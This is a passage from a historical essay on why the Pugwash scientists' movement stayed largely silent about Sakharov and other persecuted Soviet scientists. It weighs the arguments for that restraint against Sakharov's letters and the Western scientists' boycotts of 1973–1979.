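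Rotblat knew he was defending a polite fiction, that Soviet participants spoke for themselves. A debate about a public statement on Sakharov would have made that fiction hard to maintain, because every Soviet participant would have had to show whose orders he was under. Rotblat did not draw this conclusion, but it is a better reason for restraint than most of those Pugwash's leaders gave.

Rotblat's examples are evidence against breaking off contact, but much weaker evidence for saying nothing. A joint American-Soviet arms control group, an offshoot of Pugwash with closer ties to the two governments, stopped abruptly when the Vietnam war became serious, while Pugwash went on talking about Vietnam. After the invasion of Afghanistan, many American scientific bodies suspended relations with the Soviet Union, and Pugwash again carried on. These contacts stopped because one side would not meet.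 Rotblat gave no instance of Soviet scientists walking out because their colleagues had criticised Moscow, and it is possible to keep meeting people while objecting to what their government does.

### What Rehovot recommended, and who disagreed

The symposium's report, meant as advice for the 1982 conference in Warsaw, listed what most of the thirty participants thought commendable. They thought Pugwash's principal concern should still be to avoid nuclear war, because such a war would be terrible for rich and poor countries alike and fear of it ought to move everyone, whereas many other organisations were already working on the problems of the Third World. They also wanted to re-emphasise that all discussions were private, and thought Pugwash worked best by "normally retaining a low profile", though it should make its views widely known where appropriate.

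One recommendation could have helped refuseniks. The participants wanted the Council to press national groups to reflect their countries' scientific communities "as broadly as possible". Taken literally, this meant asking the Soviet group to include some refuseniks. But the participants also wanted to protect the independence of national groups, which gave the Soviet group an easy reason to refuse.

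Emelyanov wrote that the Soviet Pugwash Committee wanted the movement to concentrate on peace and disarmament. Bernard Feld and the Israeli physicist Shalheveth Freier wanted much the same focus for their own reasons, so it would be unfair to call it a Soviet imposition. Freier even thought this focus should lead Pugwash to choose more "unpalatable" topics.

Röling hoped somebody would deal with human rights. Hardly anyone did, but several of the other papers came close to the subject. In "Some Disrespectful Thoughts", Etienne Bauer, a French participant, observed that participants were supposed to speak as individuals and not for their governments, "which is not equally true for all the members". He asked whether the Brezhnev doctrine, under which a socialist country had to stay socialist, was a form of imperialism that led to armaments. He also asked whether it was progress for a country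 to escape imperialism if its citizens then fell into the hands of a local dictator's police. Still, he thought small, secret meetings were more effective than ever.

William Epstein, a Canadian disarmament specialist, wanted Pugwash to go public because he thought only public opinion could force governments to disarm. But his concern was arms, and a more outspoken Pugwash might still have said no more about Sakharov. The Nigerian astronomer Samuel Okoye raised a deeper objection. He asked whether people who had shown no real interest in the quality of human life had any moral right to pronounce on the survival of the species, and he wanted Pugwash to pay more attention to justice. He was thinking of the world's poor, but his question could also apply to the treatment of prisoners.

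Klaus Gottstein, a German physicist, came nearest to Sakharov's view. In a paper that the Soviet participants at Rehovot could read, he wrote that mistrust and the usual justification for armaments would persist "as long as the spreading of new ideas is prevented by force". He also sympathised with participants from socialist countries, who had to work for mutual trust without breaking their societies' rules.

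### Who had a veto?

The Soviet bloc had too few seats to control Pugwash's Council. The plan put to the 1977 conference in Munich, included in Pugwash's *Peace and Security in a Changing World* (1977), gave the United States and the Soviet Union three each of the 21 elected seats. Six other Warsaw Pact countries shared another three. The remaining members could easily have outvoted the bloc, but the custom of consensus protected the Soviet Union from criticism. Ordinary participants did not have to agree to the group's statements, as the Peace Calendar, a Canadian disarmament paper, explained after a conference in the 1980s. Only the agreement of the Council and the Executive Committee counted. Pugwash listed Markov, who had signed the 1973 letter against Sakharov, among the ten people present at the Executive Committee's meeting in December 1976.

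Workshops often followed the same custom, as one on chemical weapons did in April 1981. Its 27 participants, from 19 countries, included Matthew Meselson and a US Army colonel, as well as two Soviet chemists, one of whom, Oleg Reutov, had also signed the 1973 letter. They adopted a joint report, which Pugwash published that month. In it they described as "of particular concern" an American decision to build a plant for binary nerve gas, a weapon that mixes two less poisonous chemicals on its way to the target. They also discussed complaints that chemical weapons had been used. Two participants later wrote that there had been reports of such use in eight conflicts since June 1979. In the joint report, the participants wrote that these complaints had badly damaged confidence and proposed a procedure for investigating them, but they did not name any of the accused countries.

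Caution may explain why the joint report mentioned the American decision but did not name the governments accused of using chemical weapons, since the decision was on the public record and those governments denied the accusation. But caution does not explain why the report expressed no concern about existing Soviet chemical stocks, which were within its subject. Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist at the workshop, described the two superpowers in a signed paper as the "prime possessors" of chemical weapons, but the joint report left this out. It also omitted his argument that an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk showed that the treaty banning biological weapons had dangerously weak provisions for checking compliance, though this was arguably off the subject.

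Soviet secrecy made the imbalance worse. An American weapons programme had to get through Congress, where anyone could read about it and object, while the Soviet government published almost nothing about its own programmes. If a group discussed only facts that all its members would acknowledge, it would have far more to say about the United States than about the Soviet Union.

The consensus rule gave Western members a veto as well as Soviet members. The Americans could have refused to criticise the neutron bomb unless the Council also said something about Orlov, who was then in custody. They seldom had a reason to, because many of them disliked the neutron bomb and lost nothing at home by saying so. Soviet members did sometimes accept a request addressed to their own government. In May 1981 the Executive Committee asked both superpowers to halt the deployment of medium-range missiles in Europe.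 But the Soviet members risked little by agreeing, because Brezhnev had proposed a moratorium himself in February.

### Ways round the rule

Speaking up for Sakharov did not require the Council's agreement. Calogero had shown one way to do it a few days before Rehovot. For a workshop in Geneva, attended by Markov, Pavlichenko and an official of the Soviet Central Committee, he wrote a paper on what would happen if Soviet troops entered Poland. He predicted that arms control would have to wait "perhaps for a whole generation", that scientific cooperation would collapse, and that Moscow would alienate much of the Western left, including the Italian Communist Party. He was careful to say that this was a forecast and not a threat, and that the consequences would come from public feeling that no government could safely ignore.

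Pugwash printed Calogero's paper under his name in July, and the Soviet participants still came to Banff in August. Pugwash could have used a similar paper to tell the same officials that Sakharov's exile was losing them scientific contacts and Western support for arms control, but no such paper is known. It would have been harder to write, because Calogero was warning against something the Soviet Union had not yet done, and he took care to argue that a freer Poland would be good for Soviet security.

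National groups could also speak in their own names. The Dutch group issued a statement on the neutron bomb, which Pugwash published in its January 1978 newsletter. Rudolf Peierls and Carlo Schaerf, two physicists at Rehovot, suggested that one person write and sign an account of each working group's discussion, making clear that it did not commit the group. If a disagreement had clarified the issue, two or more participants with different views would write the account together. Pugwash could then have recorded an argument about Sakharov without asking anybody to endorse the outcome.

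Pugwash's leaders later used the simplest method, an open letter. In 1988 an Israeli court convicted Mordechai Vanunu, who had given a British newspaper details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Twenty-seven scientists publicly appealed to the court on his behalf, among them Peierls and Dorothy Hodgkin, who was still Pugwash's president. Pugwash reprinted the appeal in its newsletter, and Kaplan added an editorial wishing "more power" to whistleblowers of conscience in all fields. Freier was on the Council, but the letter did not need his or anyone else's consent. Vanunu's case differed somewhat from the Soviet cases because his offence concerned nuclear weapons, Pugwash's main subject, and because Israeli scientists, unlike Soviet ones, did not depend on their government's goodwill to attend. Still, the officers evidently did not think a personal appeal for a prisoner was improper in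 itself.

### Four reasons for keeping quiet

Defenders of Pugwash tend to conflate four claims: that nuclear war matters more than human rights, that human rights were outside Pugwash's competence, that public protest does no good, and that it endangers Soviet colleagues. Each claim needs a separate answer, since a person can accept one and reject the rest.

The argument about preventing nuclear war is clearly strong. Bernard Lown, the American cardiologist who helped found an East-West movement of doctors against nuclear war, said he was not indifferent to other human rights, but "the right to survival" came before them all. Chronicles, a conservative magazine, quoted the passage and attacked him for it. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of nuclear war can seem to outweigh other concerns. If such a war would kill 500 million people, lowering its probability by one in a million saves 500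 lives on average.

But Lown's ranking justifies silence about Sakharov only if the two goals conflicted, that is, if speaking out would have driven the Soviet scientists away and losing them would have made war more likely. Pugwash's leaders gave little evidence for the first claim. On the second, Calogero wrote in 1981 that even the influence people gained by working through Pugwash was "marginal, perhaps negligible". In 2014, though, he credited Pugwash with a significant part in most arms control treaties and in the end of the Cold War, and thought these achievements hard to document but also hard to deny. A defender can rightly answer that with stakes this high, even a tiny influence is enough, but Sakharov's supporters can make the same argument for speaking out. If censorship makes a state even slightly more dangerous to its neighbours, as Gottstein and Sakharov both thought, then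 making that state slightly more open could also save a great many lives.

The argument from competence is the weakest of the four, because Pugwash's own programme already included related subjects. At Munich in August 1977, one working group was to discuss the free circulation of people and ideas outside Europe and how far governments were carrying out the Helsinki agreement, and another was to consider science and ethics. Calogero's own test for a topic was how "peculiarly appropriate" a contribution from Pugwash would be, and it is hard to think of a human rights question better suited to an association of scientists than the imprisonment of scientists. The Federation of American Scientists had made a similar point to the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which also had members on both sides of the Cold War and had written scientists' rights into its constitution. At the World Federation's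 thirtieth anniversary meeting, the American observer asked what it was doing to protect those rights.

A better argument is that different scientists' organisations had different jobs, and some of Pugwash's participants did take up human rights elsewhere. According to an *Editor's Note* (1981) printed with a letter from Sakharov, American scientists met at Rockefeller University in New York on 1 and 2 May 1981 to honour his sixtieth birthday. The speakers included Victor Weisskopf, who had been at the first Pugwash conference, and Jerome Wiesner, who had negotiated with its committee in 1960. This is a fair answer to the charge that Western participants did not care. It works less well as a defence of Pugwash as an institution, because Pugwash took up NATO's missiles and Israel's air raid itself rather than leaving them to other organisations.

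Calogero was scathing about how useless public protest was. Going public would get Pugwash "a few headlines in a few newspapers", which he thought ridiculously little compared with what Pugwash could do through discreet contacts. He had some evidence on his side. A paper for the Munich conference admitted that the Council's public statements took great effort to draft and got hardly any publicity. Some participants at the Geneva workshop of May 1981 also worried that public pressure worked very differently on Western and Eastern governments, since a Soviet leader did not have to face voters.

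The Council's statements probably got little attention because they were predictable. Newspapers would surely have noticed a rebuke to Moscow from an organisation with Soviet academicians on its Council. Soviet leaders did not fear elections, but they did not want to lose Western science, and Philip Handler's letter of 1973 seems to have got results. Pugwash's leaders therefore could not simply assume that protest was futile, though one success does not show that it usually works. They also did not have to choose between public protest and private appeals, since someone making a private appeal can point to public anger.

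The remaining argument for restraint was the danger to Soviet colleagues, which varied from person to person. The Soviet scientists who came to Pugwash risked their permission to travel and their influence at home. If the Council had asked them to endorse a statement on Sakharov, they would have had to defy their government or defend his exile, and sparing them that choice was a decent motive. But a letter signed only by Western scientists required no such choice. The authorities might still have kept the Soviet participants at home in retaliation, which would have been a real loss to Pugwash but a much smaller hardship than a labour camp.

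Publicity could bring the prisoners and exiles harsher treatment. Outsiders could not judge this risk well, and it was reasonable to hesitate before taking it on someone else's behalf. The persecuted scientists themselves were best placed to decide. Sakharov had written to Pugwash in 1975, so its leaders did not have to guess his view.

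## What did Sakharov ask of Pugwash?

Sakharov wanted Pugwash to hold both superpowers to the same standards, defend human rights and protect persecuted scientists. He wrote to its participants twice, in 1975 and 1982, and *Two Letters to the Pugwash* examines the letters together. There is no sign that he asked Pugwash to stop meeting, and his other writing on arms talks suggests he would have thought that a mistake.

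### The speech for Kyoto

In the summer of 1975 Sakharov, who was still living in Moscow, wrote a speech for someone to read in his place at the Pugwash meeting in Kyoto. The text, *The Pugwash Conference in Kyoto* (1975), ended up in the archive of samizdat (uncensored writing that people copied and passed around privately) at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, the American-funded stations that broadcast to the Soviet bloc. Archivists described it in English as a speech "to be read" in his absence, but in Russian as one that had been read, so it is unclear whether the scientists in Kyoto heard it.

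The Soviet leadership knew about Sakharov's declaration to the conference. The list of Soviet documents in the Bukovsky Archive's *January-December 1975* includes a four-page report on it that the KGB sent to the Party's Central Committee on 18 July, two weeks before the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act.

Sakharov was not asking Pugwash to rescue him. He was under pressure but still free, and so were Orlov and Shcharansky, though Kovalev was in custody awaiting trial. Sakharov also sent a speech to the meeting, which suggests he would have liked to attend.

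### The letter from Gorky

By 1982 Sakharov's position was much worse. Writing from Gorky, he asked the conference participants to discuss his thoughts on peace and disarmament (Sakharov, 1982, *Appeal addressed to scientists and participants of the Pugwash Conference*). He wrote about the decline of détente, the growth of Soviet military power, Afghanistan, the repression in Poland and the secrecy of Soviet society. According to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, he linked all this to Pugwash's inability to confront the misuse of science by authoritarian states on equal terms.

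In this context, Sakharov's remark about "well-disciplined functionaries" meant that the Soviet delegates did not act as independent scientists, and that this made Pugwash less useful for dealing with global security. Western participants such as Weisskopf and Rotblat knew the delegates were not independent, but disagreed with Sakharov about how much it mattered. An obedient official can carry a message to the Kremlin, but he will not tell foreigners that his government is wrong or what it is hiding. Sakharov thought that a discussion of security needed people who could say such things.

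The letter never reached the meeting it was meant for. *Two Letters to the Pugwash* says that this was an anniversary meeting in Canada and that the text arrived in the West only months later. But the Polish ambassador's covering note in the Committee on Disarmament's *Letter dated 8 September 1982 from the Permanent Representative* (1982) confirms that Pugwash held its twenty-fifth anniversary conference in Warsaw. Sakharov may have been writing to a smaller commemoration in Canada, where Pugwash began. In either case, the people at the meeting cannot be blamed for ignoring a letter they did not have. Pugwash's leaders had less excuse once the Radio Liberty archive had included the Russian text in its 1982 series of samizdat documents.

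### The Academy's conduct

Sakharov had already described how the Soviet Academy, which supplied most of Pugwash's Soviet participants, treated a member in trouble. In *Open Letter to the President of the Academy of Sciences*, written in his first year in Gorky, Sakharov (1980) told Anatoly Alexandrov about trying to attend the Academy's general meeting that March. The Academy's rules made attendance both a right and a duty, so he asked its governing Presidium to help him get there. The reply was, "Your participation in the General Meeting is not anticipated." The evening before the meeting, he was seeing off his mother-in-law, and KGB agents stopped him from boarding the Moscow train to help with her suitcases.

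The Academy never expelled Sakharov, but he wrote that its Presidium had let him keep his membership on paper while allowing the KGB to take away one of a member's basic rights. He named eight other scientists and physicians who were serving sentences or awaiting trial, and wrote that it would have been "only natural" for the Academy to defend them. He asked Alexandrov whether the Academy's leaders were prepared to do so, and requested an open answer with reasons. He argued that scientists now bore great responsibility for the fate of the world, and so had to stay independent of bureaucracies, "especially the secret police".

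A year later he was harsher about individuals. He wrote that Soviet scientists who privately disagreed with the authorities gave excuses for conforming. Some said they were protecting a laboratory, which he thought was usually a pretext. Others were thinking of their careers or foreign travel, "a major lure in a closed country such as ours". Some of Pugwash's regular Soviet participants must have felt that temptation. He was particularly angry that the Armenian Academy of Sciences had secretly expelled Orlov while members of the Soviet Academy ignored it.

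Sakharov asked his fellow scientists to take a more public stand "at least" on persecuted colleagues and on whether the state obeyed its own laws. He did not expect them all to become dissidents, and he accepted that many were honestly doing their jobs and that this was essential. Even taking such a stand was a lot to ask, since everyone could see what had happened to him.

### Why scientists should defend one another

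These criticisms come from Sakharov's essay "The Responsibility of Scientists". He wrote it for the New York conference that marked his sixtieth birthday in May 1981. He could not attend, so the organisers showed a film of him reading it in Russian in his Gorky flat. *Physics Today* printed a translation that June.

In *The social responsibility of scientists*, Sakharov argued that scientists form "the one real worldwide community which exists today" because their subject is the same everywhere. Schrödinger's equation, he noted, is equally valid on every continent. He thought this community had already grown beyond professional interests and begun to deal with ethical questions. In his view, scientists were better informed than most people and, outside totalitarian countries, freer. They also had some influence over governments and public opinion, though he warned against exaggerating it.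 He believed that freedom always brings responsibility, so scientists had a duty to speak. By defending persecuted colleagues, he argued, the community confirmed its "international mandate", which it needed both to do successful research and to serve society.

The argument is weakest where it infers a shared duty from a shared subject, since two physicists can agree about an equation without owing each other anything more. Calogero also started from an ethos that scientists share across borders, but he concluded that Pugwash should rarely speak in public, to protect its private conversations. Sakharov would presumably answer that the ethos is worth little if scientists abandon one another when a government objects. That seems right to me about what most people mean by a community, but it is a moral claim, and the universality of physics doesn't prove it.

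Sakharov also wanted the scientific community to defend everyone whose rights a state had violated, not only scientists. The prisoners he named included priests, poets, a lawyer and several workers.

Sakharov wanted his Western colleagues to use publicity and diplomacy, and to support Amnesty International's call for a worldwide amnesty for prisoners of conscience. He considered it permissible and often necessary to interrupt scientific contacts or organise other boycotts to protect innocent people. He thought it important to demand that the Soviet Union stop jamming foreign broadcasts, a practice it had resumed in August 1980 after a seven-year break. He also asked his colleagues to press Western officials to raise cases in person with their Soviet counterparts, because Soviet leaders did not know about most of the letters addressed to them, and probably did not want to.

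Pugwash was unusually well placed to help with personal appeals. Its officers regularly met with Central Committee staff, and when Kaplan lobbied Zagladin about nerve gas, he used the kind of access Sakharov had in mind. Such an appeal would not have needed a Council vote or a mention in the newsletter.

Some of Sakharov's colleagues in Moscow doubted that private appeals were enough. In a samizdat letter of January 1983, reprinted in the pamphlet of Sakharov's writings from exile, they warned foreign scientists that the KGB would cite their visits as evidence that the West had forgotten him, even if they expressed concern privately to an official. They advised visitors to send an open appeal by registered post from Moscow, publish it in the Western press, and give copies to Academy officials and foreign correspondents. The letter concerned visits to the Soviet Union, and most Pugwash meetings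 took place elsewhere, but a Soviet delegate could also return from a meeting in Geneva and report that nobody had protested.

### Equal standards

Sakharov also disagreed with Pugwash's leaders about missiles. In April 1982 Kaplan welcomed Brezhnev's announcement that the Soviet Union had halted deployment of its medium-range missiles in Europe. He wrote in the Pugwash newsletter that there was good reason to think Pugwash's discussions had contributed to it, and that NATO's negative response "should not remain unchallenged". He wanted both sides first to freeze these weapons at existing levels, then to reduce them significantly as soon as possible.

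Sakharov (1983) set out a different view the next year in *The Danger of Thermonuclear War*, an open letter to Sidney Drell, an American physicist and friend. He complained that many campaigners against NATO's new missiles made no demands on Moscow and ignored the reason for the missiles, which was that the balance had shifted in the Soviet Union's favour during the 1970s. He wanted the Soviet Union to destroy missiles rather than move them east of the Urals, since it could easily bring them back. He also thought the United States might have to spend a few billion dollars on its large new MX missile to have something to bargain with.

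Many Western physicists would have found this hard to accept, and he may have been wrong about the MX. But it shows that he meant more by "equal standards" than adding a paragraph on prisoners to the Council's statements. He thought well-meaning people in the West were also too trusting about Soviet weapons.

### Why a closed society was dangerous

In his Nobel lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*, Sakharov (1975) called the three goals of the title "insolubly linked" and argued that nobody could achieve one while ignoring the other two. He therefore did not see human rights as a separate good cause that Pugwash had neglected. Over the years he gave several reasons for linking the goals, some better than others.

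One reason was accountability. Soviet citizens did not know how their leaders had decided to invade Afghanistan, or even who had made the decision, and they could go to prison for criticising it. In 1981 Sakharov wrote that freedom of opinion, information and movement would make such mistakes "impossible". That is too strong, since the United States had a free press and elections and still fought in Vietnam for years. More plausibly, an open society finds it harder to start such a war quietly and easier to admit that it was a mistake.

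He also worried about secrecy, because the world learned about Soviet weapons decisions only after they had taken effect. Foreign governments had to guess, and governments tend to assume the worst when they are frightened.

His third reason was about whether the Soviet Union could be trusted to keep its agreements. It had signed the United Nations covenants on human rights and the Helsinki Final Act. Sakharov wrote that governments and the public should insist that it carry out these obligations in full, as "a condition for being able to trust the signature of the USSR". If it jailed people for asking it to keep one agreement, others had little reason to expect it to keep the next.

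### Trust and verification

The usual reply is that arms control does not depend on trust. Rival states sign agreements because they distrust each other, then check that the other side complies. Missile silos are large and fixed, so satellites can count them even in a country without a free press. On this view, a government that breaks promises to its own citizens can still keep a missile treaty if it expects that cheating would be caught.

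Sakharov accepted a good deal of this. His letter to Drell is mostly about things that can be counted. He supported Drell's proposal to measure each side's nuclear strength by adding the number of missiles and bombers to the number of warheads they could deliver. He also explained why large missiles in silos were especially dangerous, using the planned MX as an example. One hundred MX missiles would carry 1,000 warheads, enough to aim two at each of 500 Soviet silos. If each warhead had a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target, both would fail 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and only 80 silos would survive. The attacker would destroy about four missiles for every one it fired, so each side would be tempted to shoot first. He wanted both sides to get rid of such missiles through steps the other could verify, and none of his proposals required the Soviet Union to become a democracy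 first.

Verification works less well on things that fit inside a building. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Pugwash had trouble with a similar question at its March 1982 workshop on chemical weapons, where participants discussed American allegations that lethal chemicals had been used in Afghanistan, Kampuchea and Laos with Soviet complicity. Most thought the published evidence was far too thin, and they suggested better ways of checking. More openness would have helped settle the matter, and it would have helped Moscow too if the allegations were false.

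Getting treaties approved was also a problem. Sakharov supported SALT II, the 1979 agreement limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but the United States did not ratify it. He blamed this mainly on the invasion of Afghanistan and other events that had upset the international balance. Satellites could have checked compliance with much of the treaty, but that did not help once American politicians had lost confidence in the Soviet Union.

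So the claim that a closed society cannot be trusted to keep any agreement is too broad. But the more a closed state can hide, the less an agreement with it is worth, and inspectors can look inside buildings only if the state becomes somewhat more open. This gives Pugwash a reason to care about Soviet secrecy even if it cared only about weapons. It is a weaker reason to take up any particular prisoner's case, although people like Orlov, who collected evidence that their government was breaking an agreement, were doing a kind of verification themselves.

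### Stop meeting, speak out, or invite other people?

In December 1975, while in Vilnius for Kovalev's trial, Sakharov said it was "absolutely unacceptable" to make conduct on human rights a precondition for disarmament negotiations, and that disarmament had to come first. Drell quoted the statement in a tribute printed alongside Sakharov's 1981 essay. In his 1983 letter to Drell, Sakharov wrote that negotiators should keep talking continuously, even when relations were strained. Pugwash's leaders could have quoted either passage in their own defence.

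Sakharov's support for boycotts is harder to reconcile with this, because Pugwash involved both scientific contact, which he was willing to interrupt, and discussion of disarmament, which he wanted to continue. He does not seem to have said whether Pugwash should be boycotted. But he twice wrote to its participants hoping they would consider his ideas, which only makes sense if he expected them to meet.

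Sakharov clearly wanted Pugwash to speak out, but it is less clear whether he wanted it to change whom it invited. His complaint about functionaries implies that he thought Pugwash should have included Soviet scientists who could speak for themselves, and the speech for Kyoto suggests that he would gladly have been one of them. He could have wanted this without wanting Pugwash to turn the official delegates away. After his release he was willing to share a platform with official guests. In February 1987, according to TIME's *Of Arms and Reforms*, he gave three speeches at an international forum in Moscow, on human rights, Soviet-American relations and the arms race.

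### What Pugwash answered

No reply from Pugwash to either letter is known, but there is evidence that its participants discussed Sakharov in private. He and Bonner went on hunger strike in 1981 to get their daughter-in-law, Liza Alexeyeva, permission to leave the country. Pugwash's January 1982 newsletter lists "the Sakharov fast" among the sensitive issues that participants at its recent workshops had discussed in closed sessions or individual conversations, along with martial law in Poland and Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights.

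The newsletter's report of the discussion counts against the harshest version of the charge, that nobody at Pugwash dared to mention Sakharov. Soviet participants could also read it in print. But people could "exchange views" on his hunger strike without asking anyone to end what he was protesting against, and the newsletter does not record who spoke, what they wanted or how the Soviet participants responded.

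The Council came closest to an official answer at Ajaccio in February 1982, when it defended its decision to meet in Warsaw, although the issue then was martial law in Poland, not Sakharov. It argued that Pugwash had to keep rivals talking in all circumstances, especially in a crisis, and that meeting in a country did not mean condoning its government. Sakharov could have agreed with both points, but neither is a reason for people who kept meeting not to say what they thought as well.

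The Council also reaffirmed that participants at any Pugwash conference must have complete freedom to discuss whatever topic the Council chose, so its own rules allowed it to put Sakharov's arguments on the agenda. The French Pugwash group, still annoyed about the two visas Canada had refused, went further. It declared that "free circulation of scientists is essential for the very existence of Pugwash", and recommended that a meeting not open, and be cancelled if necessary, when visa obstacles kept invited people away. Applying the same principle to scientists whose own government would not let them leave would have given Sakharov nearly all he could have asked for.

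A joint symposium with UNESCO, which Markov attended in Ajaccio straight after the Council's meeting, came a little closer to what Sakharov wanted. The participants drew up twelve tasks for scientists. The last was to seek the effective implementation of UNESCO's recommendation on the status of scientific researchers, which deals with their rights and working conditions, but the participants did not mention any researcher who lacked these.

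## How did Western scientists boycott the Soviet Union, and why did others refuse?

On 8 September 1973, ten days after *Pravda* printed the academicians' letter against Sakharov, Philip Handler sent two cables to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy. In the shorter one, he warned that "harassment or detention of Sakharov will have severe effects" on relations between American and Soviet scientists. He gave his reason in the longer one, which is reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980). The two governments' agreements on scientific cooperation depended on the goodwill of individual Americans, and Handler found it extremely hard to imagine that goodwill surviving if the Soviet authorities silenced Sakharov.

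Handler could not make anyone stay home, so he predicted that people would choose to. Soviet officials could not remove this threat by making a deal with him. He was particularly bitter about the forty academicians. Five of them were foreign associates of the US National Academy of Sciences, an honour Sakharov had also received that May, and Handler wrote of his "sense of shame" at what they had signed. He admitted that American scientists had also failed a colleague when they did not protect J. Robert Oppenheimer from political attack.

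Until then, the National Academy had preferred quiet diplomacy. When the Soviet authorities would not let the chemist Veniamin Levich emigrate in 1972, Handler raised it privately with Keldysh, and 413 of the Academy's 950 members wrote to Keldysh as individuals. *Science et droits de l'homme*, Rhéaume's (1999) history of international support for Sakharov, attributes Handler's change of mind to a newspaper article in which Sakharov's fellow campaigner Valery Chalidze wrote that silence never saves anybody. In the week after the cables, Handler received 48 letters of approval, one letter of complaint and one angry telephone call.

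The Soviet press campaign stopped on 9 September. Handler got much of the credit, but one day gave officials very little time to read his cable, argue about it and call off the newspapers. Time magazine listed other protesters, including the West German and Austrian chancellors and Wilbur Mills, chairman of the congressional committee handling a trade bill that Moscow badly wanted. The cables probably helped as part of this wider protest. Handler said a few years later that he was rumoured to have saved Sakharov's life, but that it was hard to tell whether such a fuss did any good. The relief was temporary. When Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, some 72 members of the Soviet Academy joined in a new denunciation.

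### Adoption

A warning that scientists may stop cooperating loses its force if none of them ever stops. In March 1976 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a method that its director, Jeremy Stone, called adoption. An American scientist would choose one persecuted colleague abroad and tell that colleague's government which forms of cooperation he was withholding until it corrected the injustice. He might close his laboratory to official visitors from the country, refuse to travel there, or drop out of an exchange programme.

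Stone's scheme needed no committee or majority. Each scientist could fit the sanction to the offence, and the sanction ended when the adopted colleague regained his rights. Stone thought this would keep scientists enthusiastic, since they were asking for something a government could grant. The main weakness, as he saw, was that adoption would work only on governments that wanted American science, though the Soviet Union clearly did.

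The Association for Computing Machinery, which represented computer scientists, was the first American scientific society to carry out such a threat. In the autumn of 1977 its council advised members to think carefully before travelling to the Soviet Union or publishing there. It also resolved not to "cooperate with or cosponsor any meetings" in the country. The association was acting on behalf of Shcharansky and Valentin Turchin. Turchin, a physicist turned computer scientist, headed Amnesty International's Moscow group and had lost his job after defending Sakharov in 1973. American computing was far ahead of Soviet computing, so the association had more to withhold than most societies did.

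Turchin left for New York that October. Rhéaume writes that he was allowed to emigrate following the association's stand, but the events were so close together that it is hard to say one caused the other. Shcharansky stayed in prison. Some societies refused to follow the association's example because they feared offending the Soviet authorities or making things worse for the dissidents. Sakharov answered this concern in a January 1978 letter to the association, telling its members not to doubt that their solidarity helped, because the government valued scientific and technical cooperation and nothing influenced it as much as a refusal to cooperate.

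The National Academy was more cautious. In 1977 it set up a human rights committee, which began with the cases of Orlov, Kovalev, five Argentines and a Uruguayan. More than a quarter of the Academy's roughly 1,100 members offered to help.

### The visits cancelled in 1978

After Orlov's trial in May 1978, scientists began cancelling trips to the Soviet Union. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Cancel USSR Visits To Protest Trial of Dissident* reported that nineteen Americans due at a symposium in Moscow that week had voted unanimously not to go. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Harvard physicist, cancelled a tour of more than three weeks. He had planned to lecture in Leningrad in memory of a Soviet friend, and decided to give his tribute in Atlanta instead. He complained that the Soviet Academy had kept a "complete silence" about Orlov through a year and a half of appeals from abroad.

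Paul Flory, a Stanford chemist and Nobel laureate, had written repeatedly to Anatoly Alexandrov, Keldysh's successor, about the imprisoned scientists and got no reply. Flory was due to open a large scientific meeting in Tashkent that October. In July he wrote again to say that he was reconsidering, and this time callers from Moscow pleaded with him to come. The first vice-president of the Soviet Academy then visited him at Stanford, accompanied by what Flory described to Congress as the usual Russian "observer". The vice-president offered every inducement he could think of but would not help the prisoners, so Flory stayed away, as did seven other Americans who were to give main lectures.

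Flory told this story to show that boycotts worked better than protests. His threat to withdraw did get the attention of senior officials who had ignored his letters, but it got him only a visit and no concession. The Soviet Academy may not have had the power to free a prisoner even if its leaders had wanted to.

### The Berkeley pledges

Andrew Sessler, a physicist and former director of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, was a friend of Orlov's. He founded SOS with two colleagues, Morris Pripstein and Denis Keefe. The group had no money at first, and Sessler recalled in *Physicists and the Eternal Struggle for Human Rights* (1995) that the founders charged a tour of the United States by Shcharansky's wife, Avital, to their own credit cards. More than 5,000 people came to hear her and the singer Joan Baez on the Berkeley campus in July 1978.

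The British physicist John Ziman and his colleagues had pointed out that scientists often protested for persecuted colleagues, but in bursts and without organisation. SOS wanted to correct this. Soviet officials could reasonably expect the indignation over each arrest to fade, and Pripstein was determined to make it last as long as the prison sentence.

The group asked scientists to sign one of two declarations. Signers of the Declaration of Conscience promised to withhold all personal cooperation with the Soviet Union until Orlov and Shcharansky were free. Signers of the Declaration of Principle could continue their existing exchanges but promised to avoid international conferences in the Soviet Union, oppose any expansion of the exchange programmes, and campaign against selling Moscow advanced technology. By March 1979, 1,750 people had signed the first and 660 the second. The Jewish Telegraphic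 Agency reported that the signers included 13 Nobel laureates, 113 members of the National Academy, and 40 per cent of Berkeley's physics and mathematics departments.

Offering partial terms was sensible because a physicist could not drop a joint experiment midway without harming Soviet colleagues who had done nothing wrong, but he could still refuse to lend his name to a conference in Moscow. SOS members disagreed over how far to go. Owen Chamberlain, a Nobel laureate on its executive committee, hoped that scientists who had not signed would go to the Soviet Union, ask after the prisoners, and let persecuted colleagues know that Americans were thinking of them.

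### How Moscow answered

In a long article in *Pravda* on 23 April 1979, five members of the Soviet Academy, two of them vice-presidents, accused Americans of obstructing scientific ties and said that somebody was pressing scientists to sign petitions. Valentin Zorin, a well-known Soviet radio commentator, added that the protesters could not know the facts of the Orlov and Shcharansky cases.

Five Nobel laureates, including Flory and Chamberlain, replied in July. They agreed that they had not seen the court records, and asked whether Zorin had. If so, they said, he should publish them. Accused of putting politics before science, they answered that the Soviet state had already done that by letting the KGB decide who could travel, sending mediocre substitutes to conferences in place of the people invited, and attaching police escorts to delegations. *Pravda* did not print the reply, but the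 Voice of America and the BBC broadcast it to Soviet listeners.

Flory took the attacks as proof that the pledges hurt. The attacks do suggest that somebody senior was worried, since the article told Soviet readers about a protest that the authorities could have ignored. But a government can loudly denounce a boycott without making any concessions to end it.

The dissidents' reaction is better evidence of whether the pledges were welcome. According to Sessler, within weeks SOS received a smuggled letter from Sakharov and Naum Meiman, a mathematician and refusenik in the Moscow Helsinki Group. They wrote on behalf of many dissidents and strongly praised what the scientists had done.

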